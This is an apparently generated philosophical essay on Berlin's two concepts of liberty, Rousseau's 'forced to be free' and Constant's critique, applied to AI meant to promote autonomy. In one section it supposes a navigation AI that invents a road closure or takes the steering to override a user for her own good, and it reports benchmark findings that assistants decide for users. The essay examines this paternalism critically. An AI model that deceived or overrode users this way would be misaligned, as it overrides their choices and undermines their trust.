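# "Forced to Be Free": Berlin's Warning About Positive Liberty and AI That Promotes Autonomy

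## Negative liberty, positive liberty and autonomy

In *The Social Contract* (1762), the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will (roughly, the will each person has as a citizen, which aims at the common interest) will be "forced to be free". The phrase sounds absurd because force usually takes freedom away, even when there are good reasons for using it. If being free means that other people leave you alone, nobody can force you to be free.

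People also use "free" to mean in charge of oneself. A gambler who has just lost the rent money may well feel unfree, although nobody made him place the bet. In this sense, Rousseau's phrase "forced to be free" at least has a meaning, since someone can fail to be in charge of himself and another person might be able to change that.

Isaiah Berlin, a political theorist and historian of ideas, made these two uses the subject of his inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958). He called being left alone "negative" liberty and being one's own master "positive" liberty, and argued that rulers had used the positive kind to justify oppressing people. "Negative" refers to the absence of interference and "positive" to the presence of control, so neither label implies praise or blame. Berlin used "liberty" and "freedom" interchangeably, as most philosophers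 do.

### A driver with nobody in the way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives an example of someone who has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. A driver turns left at a fork and right at the next crossroads. There is no traffic, there are no roadblocks, and nobody is telling her which way to go. But she is addicted to cigarettes, and both turns take her towards a tobacco shop that is about to close. She would love to be rid of the craving, and she knows that turning right will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about, but she turns right anyway.

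She is completely free in the negative sense, because no one is stopping her from going anywhere, but unfree in the positive sense, because her craving determines her decisions. One can picture negative liberty as the number of doors open to a person and positive liberty as "going through the right doors for the right reasons".

The craving counts against the driver's freedom here because she herself would rather not have it, so no outsider has to judge that smoking is bad for her. The case is harder if a passenger grabs the wheel and steers to the station. The driver has then lost negative liberty, whatever she thinks about it later. She has arguably gained positive liberty, since she is now on her way to where, on reflection, she wanted to be. The passenger could claim to have stopped her for her own good or, more boldly, to have set her free. The bolder claim is roughly what Rousseau's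 phrase means on a small scale.

### How large is the area, and who is in control?

Berlin linked negative liberty to the question of how large the area is in which others leave a person alone to do what they are able to do. He linked positive liberty to the question of who or what controls a person and so determines that they do one thing rather than another.

A person has negative liberty to the extent that other people do not prevent her from doing what she might want to do. If freedom only required that nobody block what people actually want, they could make themselves freer by wanting less, and a slave who had stopped wishing to leave would be perfectly free. Theorists of negative liberty therefore count a locked door as a loss of liberty even if the person has never tried to open it.

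Berlin defined coercion as the deliberate interference of other human beings within the area in which a person could otherwise act. Inability alone is not coercion, so nobody has coerced a person who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or who cannot read because he is blind. On Berlin's view, a poor man may complain of coercion only if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor. Many later theorists of negative liberty are stricter about this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their point is that someone will stop a man who walks out of a shop with a jacket he cannot pay for. So even people who accept Berlin's definition can disagree about what counts as coercion. Berlin also wrote only of human beings, but people build and run AI systems, and a choice that such a system deliberately blocks is just as closed to the person who wanted it. It seems reasonable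 to count that as coercion too.

The answer to one of Berlin's two questions does not determine the answer to the other. A liberal-minded despot might interfere with his subjects much less than a democracy interferes with its citizens. His subjects would then have more negative liberty than the citizens, despite having no say in who governs them.

Positive liberty starts from the wish to be one's own master. Berlin described it as wanting to be "a subject, not an object", someone moved by his own reasons and purposes and able to explain his choices by referring to them. He saw nothing sinister in this wish. It can belong to an individual, like the driver who wants to be rid of her craving, or to a whole people that wants to rule itself. In Rousseau's collective version, a citizen is free by taking part in a community that governs its own affairs.

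Berlin thought the two ideals fundamentally conflicted. In a 1962 television interview (transcript on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page), he explained that if the source of control lies in me, or in "my" nation or church, the amount of control comes to matter much less. He saw "no possibility of reconciliation" between that attitude and the liberal one. This is probably too strong as a claim about individuals, since the driver can want the roads open and also want to be rid of the craving without conflict. It is more plausible as a claim about governments.

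### Autonomy

Autonomy is the individual form of positive liberty, and the one that matters most for AI. A person is autonomous when she governs her life by reasons and values that are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts these with reasons that come from "manipulative or distorting external forces". Some philosophers distinguish autonomy from freedom, using "freedom" for the ability to act on one's desires and "autonomy" for whether those desires are one's own. On this usage, a man who can do whatever he wants, but wants only what an advertiser trained him to want, would be free but not autonomous.

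Most theories of autonomy set two kinds of conditions. Competency conditions require that a person can think rationally, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires she acts on are really hers, which many philosophers take to mean that she can reflect on them and endorse them. The smoking driver can meet the competency conditions in most of her life and still fail the authenticity conditions at the crossroads, because on reflection she rejects the desire she is acting on. It is quite normal for a person to be autonomous in general but not about smoking.

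How much autonomy an ordinary adult has depends on whether the word refers to basic or ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Nearly all adults have it, and it gives them grounds to object when others try to run their lives. Ideal autonomy is being as authentic and as free of manipulation as a person could possibly be, and perhaps nobody has it. The difference matters when someone sets out to *increase* autonomy. Basic autonomy is a threshold, and once a person is over it others should back off. Ideal autonomy sets no such limit, so anyone who aims at it will find something to improve in everyone.

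### Paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* contains a more exact analysis in three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit the other person.

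Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example of paternalism. A doctor hiding a diagnosis from a patient is another, and it shows that paternalism can work through lies or withheld information instead of force. A "nudge" is gentler still. It changes how options are presented to make one choice more likely without removing any other, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. Defenders of nudges point out that nobody loses an option, so negative liberty stays intact. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), an essay on how AI advice could shape people's thinking, argues instead that when AI systems nudge everyone at once, the practice threatens to become "a kind of soft totalitarianism".

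Many people accept some paternalism, and Berlin allowed that coercing someone for his own good may occasionally benefit him. An honest paternalist admits that the coercion reduced the person's freedom in exchange for something else, such as health or safety. As Berlin said in the 1962 interview, "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

The harm in paternalism is harder to see when its aim is to protect autonomy itself. A government might ban mind-destroying drugs on the grounds that they would leave people unable to govern their own lives. John Stuart Mill argued in a similar way against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The reasoning is that restricting a person's autonomy a little now will give her more of it over her lifetime. This is a good argument against allowing slavery contracts, but it has no obvious limit, because nearly any interference can be defended as a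 way to increase someone's later independence.

### An AI that aims at autonomy

An *autonomy-maximizing* AI aims to make people's autonomy as great as it can. By contrast, an AI that merely refrains from interfering works on whatever tasks people give it and treats their choices as limits on what it may do.

Each of them could be the navigation system in the smoker's car. The non-interfering system gives her directions to the tobacco shop when she asks for them. The autonomy-maximizing system has a reason to do something about her craving. It might only mention the train, but it might also invent a road closure, or take over the steering and drive to the station. The objective alone rules out the last two only if they would reduce her autonomy more than they increase it, and the system itself estimates whether they would.

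Developers now write something like autonomy into their rules. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines this as strengthening "people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". That is close to autonomy as an aim, but OpenAI does not ask its models to maximize it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue by themselves. The models are meant to follow a chain of command instead, partly out of respect for human autonomy. So for OpenAI, autonomy is largely a reason for the model to do as people ask. An autonomy-maximizing AI would instead judge a user's instruction by whether following it raised or lowered total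 autonomy.

The difference shows when a user tells an assistant to make every decision for her from now on, including what she eats, which job she takes and which friends she replies to, and never to explain its choices. The assistant can either obey or make her decide for herself.

There is a decent case for obeying. The request concerns her own life, people have always handed decisions to doctors, accountants and spouses, and someone who insists on working everything out for herself may get very little done. But after a few months, her days would follow from reasons she has never heard, so she would hardly be governing her life by reasons of her own. The ban on explanations makes this worse because it keeps her from examining those reasons and adopting or rejecting them.

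If the assistant refuses her request and makes her decide instead, it acts without her consent and for her own good, which clearly meets two of the three conditions for paternalism. It is less clear that a refusal meets the third, interference. By Berlin's definition the refusal is not coercion, because she can still toss a coin or ask her sister. It would be coercion if the assistant also ran her bank account and calendar and kept them locked until she gave her reasons.

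*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder version of the request. A language model wrote 500 messages in which a user asks an assistant to make an important life decision, gives a reason why it should (stress, for instance) and promises to act on the answer. Another model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for failing to leave the decision with the user. The 25 models tested averaged 39%. Anthropic's models averaged about 60%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Typically an assistant expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

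Another test in the same benchmark suggests that an assistant can insist that people decide for themselves without respecting what they decide. The user holds some eccentric value, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional like money. An assistant scores well if it goes along with the eccentric value and badly if it steers the user back to the money. Anthropic's models were the best at handing decisions back, but they came last among the developers on this test, at 25%.

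It is also not obvious what counts as supporting someone's agency. When Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers score a sample of the replies, the agreement between a single worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They discourage treating the benchmark as a score to maximize, which seems wise.

Most users would not ask for anything so extreme. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to share tasks with AI agents, judged separately how much of the work an AI should do and who should hold authority over consequential decisions. An assistant could respect that distinction by doing the work and pausing for approval at points the user has picked. This works well in ordinary cases, but it doesn't help with a user who wants no pauses. In her case, the assistant must choose between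 doing what she says and building up her capacity to run her own life.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, raises the general question of when an AI may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term good. If that good is her autonomy, the AI could reason as Berlin feared a ruler would, from the premise that freedom is self-mastery to the conclusion that compelling her sets her free. Does an autonomy-maximizing AI reason this way? If so, would building AI to aim at negative liberty, and leave people alone, avoid the danger?

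## Rousseau on being forced to be free

Rousseau begins his argument in *The Social Contract* with the remark that man is born free and "everywhere he is in chains". He then asks what could make the chains legitimate, rather than calling for them to be broken.

Rousseau argues that force can't create a right to rule. If it could, anyone strong enough to disobey would have a right to disobey. A robber's pistol is a power too, but nobody has a duty to hand over a purse he could keep. A contract of submission can't create that right either, because someone who gave himself away as a slave would be out of his mind, and "madness creates no right". So Rousseau, who wrote the phrase "forced to be free", also thought that no one could rightfully sign his freedom away.

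### Obeying only yourself

Rousseau supposes that people have reached a point where nobody can survive alone, so they have to pool their strength. But a man's strength and liberty are his main means of staying alive, so he would be foolish to pledge them carelessly. The problem is to find an association that protects every member with the force of all, and in which each may "still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". This is harder to achieve than the usual bargain, in which people give up some freedom for safety.

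In Rousseau's solution, every member hands himself over, "together with all his rights", to the whole community. Because everybody gives up everything, the terms are the same for all and nobody gains by making them harsh. If people kept some rights, no common judge could settle disputes between them and the public, and each would end up judging his own case. Rousseau concludes that a person who gives himself to all "gives himself to nobody", because he gains the same right over the others that he grants them over himself.

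In Book II Rousseau softens this. A citizen gives up only as much of his goods and liberty as the community needs to control. But the Sovereign, his name for the citizens acting together as lawmakers, is "sole judge of what is important", so the protected area is only as large as the lawmakers decide. A law must come from all and apply to all, however, which limits what they can do. They can tax all carriage owners, for example, but can't single out one they dislike. Rousseau expected a lot from this rule, because people who must live under a law have a reason to make it bearable.

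### The general will

Citizens under such laws obey only themselves if the will behind the laws is their own. Each has a particular will as a private man, which aims at his own interests, and the general will as a citizen, which aims at the interest he shares with the rest. The two can conflict, rather as the smoker in the car wants cigarettes and also wants to be rid of the craving.

Rousseau calls the sum of everyone's private wants the "will of all". To find the general will, he tells the reader to take away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another" and keep what remains. The arithmetic is obscure, but one way to picture it is a town that needs a road to the market, where each household wants the road to run past its own door. Those wishes cancel, because a detour for one household delays the others. Their shared wish for a road that reaches the market remains.

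Rousseau doesn't expect every vote to produce this result. Citizens need adequate information, and each should "think only his own thoughts". Once factions form, people vote with their faction, and if one faction outnumbers all the others, the winning opinion is only a private one. The vote need not be unanimous, but Rousseau adds in a note that every vote must be counted, since the will is no longer general if anyone is left out.

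Rousseau holds that the general will is always right because it aims, by definition, at the common good, but that the people who try to find it often make mistakes. He writes that the people "is never corrupted, but it is often deceived". Most of the problems in his theory come from this gap between the general will and what people believe it to be.

### What the compulsion is for

"Forced to be free" comes at the end of a passage about a man who wants the benefits of the state without contributing to it. He sees what he owes the common cause as a gift that others would hardly miss and that would be painful for him to give. Rousseau writes that if this continued, it would be the "undoing of the body politic".

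An invented example shows why. A hundred households live by a river and vote for a flood wall, with a levy of 100 coins each. Every coin spent on the wall gives two coins' worth of protection, spread evenly over the town. If all pay, each household gets 200 coins' worth of protection, and if nobody pays, each keeps its 100 coins. But if one citizen, Claire, refuses while the rest pay, she gets 198 coins' worth of protection from her neighbours' money and keeps her own 100. Refusing leaves her 98 coins better off whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so if the town can't collect the levy, it may well end up with no wall, which is worse for everyone than if all had paid.

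Rousseau's remedy is a tacit undertaking in the social contract that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will. "This means nothing less than that he will be forced to be free", he writes, because the arrangement gives each citizen to his country and so "secures him against all personal dependence". Without it, he thinks, civil obligation would be absurd and tyrannical.

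Personal dependence means being at the mercy of a particular person, such as a landlord or a rich neighbour. If the town cannot collect the levy, perhaps the richest household builds the wall and decides who may live behind it, and at what price. Claire would then keep her 100 coins but be at that household's mercy. Understood this way, "forced to be free" isn't much of a paradox, because the town forces her to pay for an arrangement that keeps her, and everyone else, out of a rich man's power.

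It helps that Claire voted for the levy, though not because her vote was a promise. Rousseau thinks it is "absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". He would say the law stands because the people who could repeal it have not done so. Claire may argue for repeal at the next assembly. But she wants to be excused while the others pay, and the citizens could not make that a law, since laws apply to everyone.

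Under the social contract, Rousseau says, a man gives up his natural liberty, which is limited only by his own strength, and gains civil liberty, which is limited by the general will. He also gains "moral liberty", because acting on mere appetite is slavery, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is ...". This is an account of positive liberty, written nearly two centuries before Berlin's lecture.

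Moral liberty would be a risky basis for the case for compulsion, though. Rousseau introduces it at the end of a chapter, then says that he has already said too much and that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his subject. He also doesn't discuss the problem that force can make Claire pay but can't make her obey a law she gives herself. If she pays only because the collector is at the door, she is doing what the collector wants.

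### The citizen who voted no

Her neighbour Denis voted against the levy, but the collector comes to him too. Rousseau himself asks how opponents can be free and also subject to laws they never agreed to.

Part of Rousseau's answer is that the outvoted members had already agreed to be bound by the majority. The social contract requires everyone's consent, and people who refuse it are not members. Once the state exists, living there counts as consent. In a note, Rousseau restricts this to free states, because elsewhere a man's family or property, or the lack of anywhere to go, may keep him in a country against his will. But those things keep people in free states too. If Denis owns a house where his elderly mother lives, his staying is little evidence of what he thinks of the town's constitution.

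Agreeing to a voting procedure is not the same as obeying only yourself. Someone who agrees to settle a dispute by tossing a coin ought to accept the result, but that doesn't make the result his will. So Rousseau makes a bolder claim. When the people vote on a law, he says, they are judging whether it conforms to the general will, which is the will of each of them, and not whether they like it. If the vote goes against me, "this proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken" about what the general will was. Had my opinion won, he argues, I would have got the opposite of what I willed, and in that case I would not have been free.

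How convincing this is depends on why Denis voted no. If he thought the wall would be good for the town and just didn't want to pay, he answered the wrong question, and Rousseau can fairly reply that Denis wants the wall too but put his private interest first.

Now suppose Denis voted no because he thinks the wall will fail and the money would be better spent on moving the lowest houses. He has answered the question Rousseau wanted him to answer, and 70 of his neighbours disagree. He should probably take their disagreement seriously. Philosophers have often defended Rousseau on this point with a theorem the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is above 99%. The theorem also gives a reason for Rousseau's dislike of factions, since people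 who copy their faction's vote add no independent judgment. However, if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because they all believe the same bad engineer, a large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

Rousseau partly allows for this. Being outvoted shows that a man was mistaken only if "all the qualities of the general will still reside in the majority", and when they do not, liberty is no longer possible whichever side he takes. Rousseau also thinks graver questions should require something closer to unanimity. But he gives Denis no way to show that the majority has lost the qualities of the general will. If Denis says the majority has stopped looking for the common good, it can reply that he is mistaken about that too.

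Even if the majority were always right, that would show only that Denis was wrong about what is good for the town. It takes a further step to say that he was wrong about what he willed. Hatch (2024) gives a useful example in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, though he uses it to defend Rousseau. Someone wants to adopt the best diet, which happens to be the Mediterranean one. In one sense he wants the Mediterranean diet, since it fits his description. In another sense he doesn't, because he may not know that it is the best.

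A cook could exploit this. He could refuse the man's order for steak, bring him sardines every night, and truthfully say that the man wants this diet, in the sense that he wants the best diet and this is it. The man would still have lost control of his dinner. Denis wants whatever is best for the town, so if the wall is best, he wants the wall in the same sense. But when people say they obey only themselves, they surely mean that they act on their own view of what to do, and Denis is acting on his neighbours' view. I think this is where "I obey only myself" stops being believable, and it is close to the step that Berlin attacked.

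### The lawgiver

If citizens always want the common good but often can't see it, they have good reason to look for someone who can. Rousseau asks how a "blind multitude, which often does not know what it wills", could ever design a system of laws. He argues that individuals see the good but reject it, so others must compel them to bring their wills into line with their reason, while the public wants the good but doesn't see it and must be taught to.

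Rousseau therefore introduces the lawgiver, a figure like Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's constitution. Ideally, the lawgiver would be a superior intelligence that understood all human passions but felt none of them, and whose happiness did not depend on ours. Rousseau concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws", though a modern reader may think of an AI instead. Besides drafting laws, the lawgiver must feel able to change human nature and turn people who are complete in themselves into parts of a larger whole.

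Rousseau's lawgiver would make a terrifying ruler, but Rousseau gives him no office and no right to pass laws. Lycurgus gave up his throne before he began drafting laws. The people must vote freely on every proposal, and they can't give up this right even if they want to, because nobody can be sure that one man's will matches the general will until they have voted. This safeguard is much stronger than Rousseau's reputation suggests. It rules out an adviser who says he needn't ask the people because he knows what they really want.

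Rousseau then weakens the requirement that the people consent to their laws. A people without good laws does not yet have the public spirit to appreciate them, so the lawgiver can't persuade them by argument, and he has no power to force them. Rousseau says founders throughout history have solved this by crediting their own wisdom to the gods, and he plainly admires those who succeeded. But people who vote for a law because they think a god wrote it are voting on false information, and Rousseau himself had said that the people need adequate information to find the general will. It is therefore doubtful whether their votes count as consent.

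### What kind of thing is the general will?

Neuhouser (1993), in *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will*, argues that Rousseau's general will secures citizens' freedom in two ways. It is a precondition of their freedom because people who live under common laws need not be subject to one another's wills. It also embodies their freedom because the will they obey is their own. Neuhouser thinks the two accounts are compatible and that Rousseau needs both.

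The precondition is the easier one to accept, and it fits both the reason Rousseau gives for compulsion and his *Letters from the Mountain*. There he wrote that liberty is less a matter of doing your own will than of "not being subject to the will of another", and of not subjecting anyone else's will to yours. Philosophers now call something close to this non-domination. Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the idea, agrees with Rousseau about what freedom is but not about how to protect it. Rousseau gave all authority to a single assembly, and Pettit wants citizens to be able to contest what any assembly decides.

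On this reading Denis needn't have been mistaken about anything. He is freer in a town that can collect its taxes than in one where the rich man owns the wall. But that is true of the system as a whole, and it doesn't follow that the collector makes Denis freer by taking his 100 coins. If the town had quietly excused only him, the wall would still stand and he would be just as safe from the rich man. Fairness to the others is a good reason not to excuse him.

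The same gap appears in one of Rousseau's notes. He reports that at Genoa the word "Liberty" stood over the prisons and on the chains of the galley slaves, and he approves because criminals are what stops citizens from being free. That is a reason to think the chains make other citizens free, but it doesn't show that the man wearing them is free.

Bertram (2012), in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will*, finds another tension in the book. Sometimes the general will is what the people decide when they make laws together, and sometimes it is a "transcendent fact" about the society, which their decisions may or may not match. The claim that the general will stays "constant, unalterable and pure" while citizens sell their votes fits only the transcendent version. Bertram thinks the two may be reconcilable in Rousseau's own work, but later readers took up one or the other.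 The choice matters a great deal because a ruler has to hold a vote to find out what the general will is if it is what the assembly decides, but if it stands above every vote, he can announce that he has found it, as some of the French revolutionaries did.

In *The Force of Freedom*, Affeldt (1999) reads the clause about force as part of Rousseau's account of how a human being turns from a "stupid, limited animal" into a person with moral freedom. On that view, Claire's 100 coins matter less than the kind of person she becomes by living under common laws. This makes the phrase seem less like an excuse for coercion and more like a claim about upbringing. Parents make children do things so that the children can later run their own lives. But Claire and Denis are adults, and a state that tries to shape its citizens' characters claims more power over them than one that only collects taxes.

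Hatch tries to defend the claim that Denis obeys only himself. He thinks the general will requires both a voting procedure and a conception of the common good, because a will is an ability to decide what to do in the light of some idea of what is good. Interpreters go wrong, in his view, by treating it as only one of the two. Citizens share the general will as judges on a supreme court share the power to decide cases, so none of them can use it alone. Voting is therefore essential. If one partner in a couple replaces the television without asking, the couple did not decide to buy it, even if the purchase suits them both.

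He then distinguishes two ways of taking part. If Denis treats his vote as an expression of what he wants, he has only "shareholder's freedom", a small stake in decisions that other people can win. He can instead treat it as his contribution to a question the town is deciding together. Musicians playing a melody adjust their tempo to one another, and a good player doesn't feel each adjustment as a defeat, because the aim was to play it together. A citizen who votes in this second way has no settled will about the levy until the votes are counted, and then the result is his will.

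Families and committees do work this way on good days, and a member who lost the argument can still sincerely say "we decided". Hatch's citizens also keep their private wills, and the shared decision binds them only if it really aimed at the common good. But he openly says that citizens need a changed nature. Rousseau wrote in *Emile*, his book on education, that good institutions "denature" a man so that he no longer feels himself to be a separate unit. If Denis is not like that, and most people are not, the collector is still at his door and he has shareholder's freedom.

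If the citizen *is* like that, we would want to know how he became that way. Near the start of the book Rousseau says that slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire of escaping from them". So Rousseau knew that a person can be at peace with his condition because it has shaped him. He would presumably reply that the citizen, unlike the slave, lives under laws that he votes on and that bind everybody equally. That is a good answer as long as the votes are honest and the laws treat people equally.

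### Constant's objection

Benjamin Constant, a French-Swiss writer looking back on the French Revolution, doubted that they would. In *Principles of Politics*, a manuscript of 1806, he agreed with Rousseau that legitimate authority can come only from the general will, since the alternative is force. But he considered the extent of that authority a separate question, and thought Rousseau had gone badly wrong in making it unlimited. He blamed that idea for the crimes of the Revolution.

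Rousseau argued that the Sovereign need give its subjects no guarantees, because a body made up of all the citizens can't wish to hurt them all. Constant replied that such a body can't itself collect a levy or arrest a man, so it has to delegate. Once it does, he argued, the contract no longer gives the protections Rousseau claimed for it. Giving yourself to all no longer means giving yourself to nobody, because you have surrendered yourself "to those who act in the name of all". Conditions are no longer equal, since some people command and others obey, and those who command may well gain by making things harsh.

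Rousseau saw part of this problem and separated the Sovereign, which makes laws, from the government, which only applies them. Constant thought the separation would collapse in practice. In his example, people agree that society as a whole has the right to expel a minority that has deeply offended it, but that the government does not. A government that wants to be rid of some group first makes that group hated and feared. Then it says that it can do nothing itself, but that the nation can do everything. A few frightened or hired men claim to speak for the nation, and the government gains the power that everyone had denied it.

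Even without delegation, a majority can oppress people by its own vote, and the rule that laws must apply to everyone only partly protects them. A ban on ringing church bells on Sundays applies to the whole town but burdens only the people who want to ring them. The flat levy of 100 coins also applies to everyone, but if Denis is poor it may take his food money, while the rich man barely notices it. Rousseau would have objected to the levy because, according to G. D. H. Cole's introduction to *The Social Contract*, he thought a man who has only necessities should pay no tax. But that was his opinion about good taxation, and a law can apply to everyone without following it.

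Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*, recounts that Constant later argued, in a lecture of 1819, that the ancient Greeks had understood liberty as a share in public decisions, and that Rousseau had revived this idea although it was out of date for modern people, who have diverse lives of their own to lead. In the manuscript of 1806, Constant wrote that the sovereignty of the people stops any one person from seizing power but adds nothing to what individuals are free to do, and that they could lose their freedom in spite of it "or even because of it". For him, freedom consists in the things that a person has a right to do and that "society has no right to prevent". On that view, Denis's vote on the levy isn't enough to make him free, because the town must also recognize some things that it may not do to him, however the vote goes.

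## Berlin's warning about positive liberty

Berlin thought nobody had seen the conflict between the two kinds of liberty more clearly than Constant, and he adopted much of Constant's case against Rousseau. But Constant mostly objected to how much power Rousseau gave the citizens as a body, while Berlin was more interested in how anyone could use such power on a person and sincerely call the result freedom. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who defended absolute rule, thought subjects had good reason to submit, but, as Berlin puts it, he lacked "the effrontery" to call their submission freedom.

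Berlin doesn't set out the reasoning he attacks as a numbered argument. His editor Henry Hardy, introducing the drafts of Berlin's lecture, says that he wrote with a "rhetorical scatter-gun" instead of arguing "step by explicit logical step". Still, the central passage contains five steps:

1. To be free is to be one's own master.
2. A person has a higher self and a lower self, and only the higher self counts as the person.
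3. Other people may know better than he does what his higher self wants.
4. Whatever his higher self wants, he has already chosen, even if he denies it.
5. So making him do it is not coercion. It sets him free.

### From self-mastery to compulsion

Berlin calls the metaphor of self-mastery "initially perhaps quite harmless". At first it means only that nobody else is a man's master. But a man can also be a slave to his passions, and then the master and the slave are both inside him. Plato reports that Sophocles compared love to a cruel master and said that only old age had freed him from it. Berlin treats this release as no less real than escape from a human tyrant.

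The next step adds that only the master counts as the person. Berlin lists what people have taken the master to be: reason, a "higher nature", the self that calculates what will satisfy it in the long run, the self "at its best". Struggling with oneself doesn't show that only this part counts. A man who has got over a love affair may say that he was not himself at the time, but he was still the person who had the affair. The candidates for the higher self can also conflict. A woman calculating what will satisfy her in the long run might take a secure job abroad, while at her best she would stay with her dying father. Whoever decides which of these is the real woman also decides what she must do to be free. With enough manipulation of the definition of man, Berlin remarks, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes".

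To see what the remaining steps add, suppose a second driver, Ruth, turns right at the same crossroads as the smoker who wants to be rid of her craving. Ruth is also going to buy cigarettes, but she enjoys them, knows the risks and doesn't want to stop. Her passenger is a lung doctor.

The doctor may well be a better judge of Ruth's interests than she is. In Berlin's words, he claims to know what people "truly need better than they know it themselves". Whether this follows from the idea of a higher self depends on how the doctor defines that self. If it is whatever Ruth endorses when she thinks things over, she is usually the best authority on it, and he will have to ask her. If it is reason, and reason leads everyone to the same answers, he can consult his own reason instead. Berlin thought the philosophers he was attacking had mostly taken the second view.

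The doctor's knowledge shows at most that Ruth would not resist him if she were as rational and well informed as he is. To reach step 4, he has to claim that she is already aiming at the station. He has to suppose that Ruth contains what Berlin calls an "occult entity", a rational will that the ordinary Ruth may know nothing about and that her words and actions contradict. This is the "monstrous impersonation" of "equating what X would choose if he were something he is not" with what X actually chooses. If Ruth were a strong swimmer, she might choose to swim across the river. It doesn't follow that she is choosing to swim now, and someone who threw her in could not claim that she had chosen to go in.

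The example of the smoker who hates her craving makes the bold claim seem more plausible than it is. She does want to catch the train, so "she wants to go to the station" is true of her in an ordinary sense, and the passenger could confirm this by asking her. If he says the same of Ruth, he is relying on her resemblance to the smoker, even though Ruth would tell him the opposite.

The last step is nearly sound. Anyone who accepts that the true Ruth has chosen the station, and that coercing people means thwarting their true choices, must also accept that the doctor doesn't coerce her by steering her there. Berlin would reject both the claim about Ruth and the definition of coercion. For him, coercion depends on what other people stop someone from doing, and he asks, following Constant, whether a man who sells himself into slavery is any less a slave. In Homer, Odysseus has his crew tie him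 to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He really did choose the ropes, and the crew are well justified in ignoring him when he begs to be released, but he still isn't free to leave the mast. Even a real choice, made in advance, would justify the compulsion without turning it into freedom.

People who reason in this way sometimes also treat the higher self as something larger than the person. The true self becomes "a tribe, a race, a church, a state", as Berlin writes, and the individual is one of its parts. When the whole imposes its will on a reluctant member, it achieves its own higher freedom and "therefore" his. This extension needs the extra premise that a group literally has a will and that its members belong to it as an arm belongs to a body. The five steps don't support that premise, and the doctor's case shows that one person can bully another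 without it. But the premise makes coercion easier for a ruler to justify. The doctor has to say at least something about Ruth, whereas a ruler who speaks for the nation need not know anything about the particular people he compels, because he treats them as parts of the whole.

Berlin thought people accept this extension partly because they want others to recognize them as somebody, and only their own group can fully do that. A man may therefore prefer being "bullied and misgoverned" by one of his own people, who treats him as a man and an equal, to being ruled tolerantly by an outsider of higher status. Berlin regarded this as a deep and respectable need, close to the wish to be independent. But he thought that calling this need liberty caused harm, because people could then submit to a dictator and say that he had liberated them.

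### Knowing what is good for someone

Berlin's objection is narrower than it may look, since he allows that others can know a person's good better than he does and may sometimes be right to act on it. He mentions Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may hold him back, since he cannot wish to fall into the water. In *On Liberty* Mill went further and said that this did not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires. By Berlin's definitions this is a small mistake. The passer-by had an excellent excuse, but he did interfere with a man who was walking where he liked. The mistake does little harm here because the man's actual desire is in no doubt. If there were time to ask him, he would say that he did not want to fall, and once he has heard about the bridge he can do as he pleases.

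Smallpox vaccination, which Berlin also mentions, is a harder case. Someone who has heard the arguments for it may still refuse. A town might decide to vaccinate him anyway, for his own sake or for his neighbours'. That decision might be right, but it would still be wrong to tell him that he chose to be vaccinated.

How a town describes compulsory vaccination can affect whether it chooses it. Suppose that a free clinic with good leaflets would get 95% of people vaccinated, and compulsion would get 98%. A council that admits that compulsion takes away freedom has to ask whether vaccinating three more people in every hundred justifies that loss. It might decide that it does in an epidemic but not in an ordinary year. A council that thinks compulsion liberates people sees no loss of freedom to weigh against the extra vaccinations. It would have no reason to prefer the leaflets even if they worked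 just as well, and it might count the three resisters as people it had freed.

In a passage about equality, Berlin says that a man may willingly give up some of his freedom so that others do not live in misery, and would rightly feel guilty if he were never prepared to do so. But he adds that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". The exchange may be a good one, but the man has still lost some liberty, even if the result is called "social" or "economic" freedom.

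Surgeons operate on unconscious patients without asking them, on the assumption that they would consent. This resembles the impersonation, but it is respectable because the patient can't answer, and the surgeon is making the best guess available until the patient wakes up. The doctor in Ruth's car doesn't have this justification, because Ruth has given her answer, and presuming her consent would replace what she said with something she didn't say. Berlin quotes the conservative writer Edmund Burke, who defended restraining people in their own interest by appealing to the "presumed consent of every rational creature", but in politics people can usually say whether they consent.

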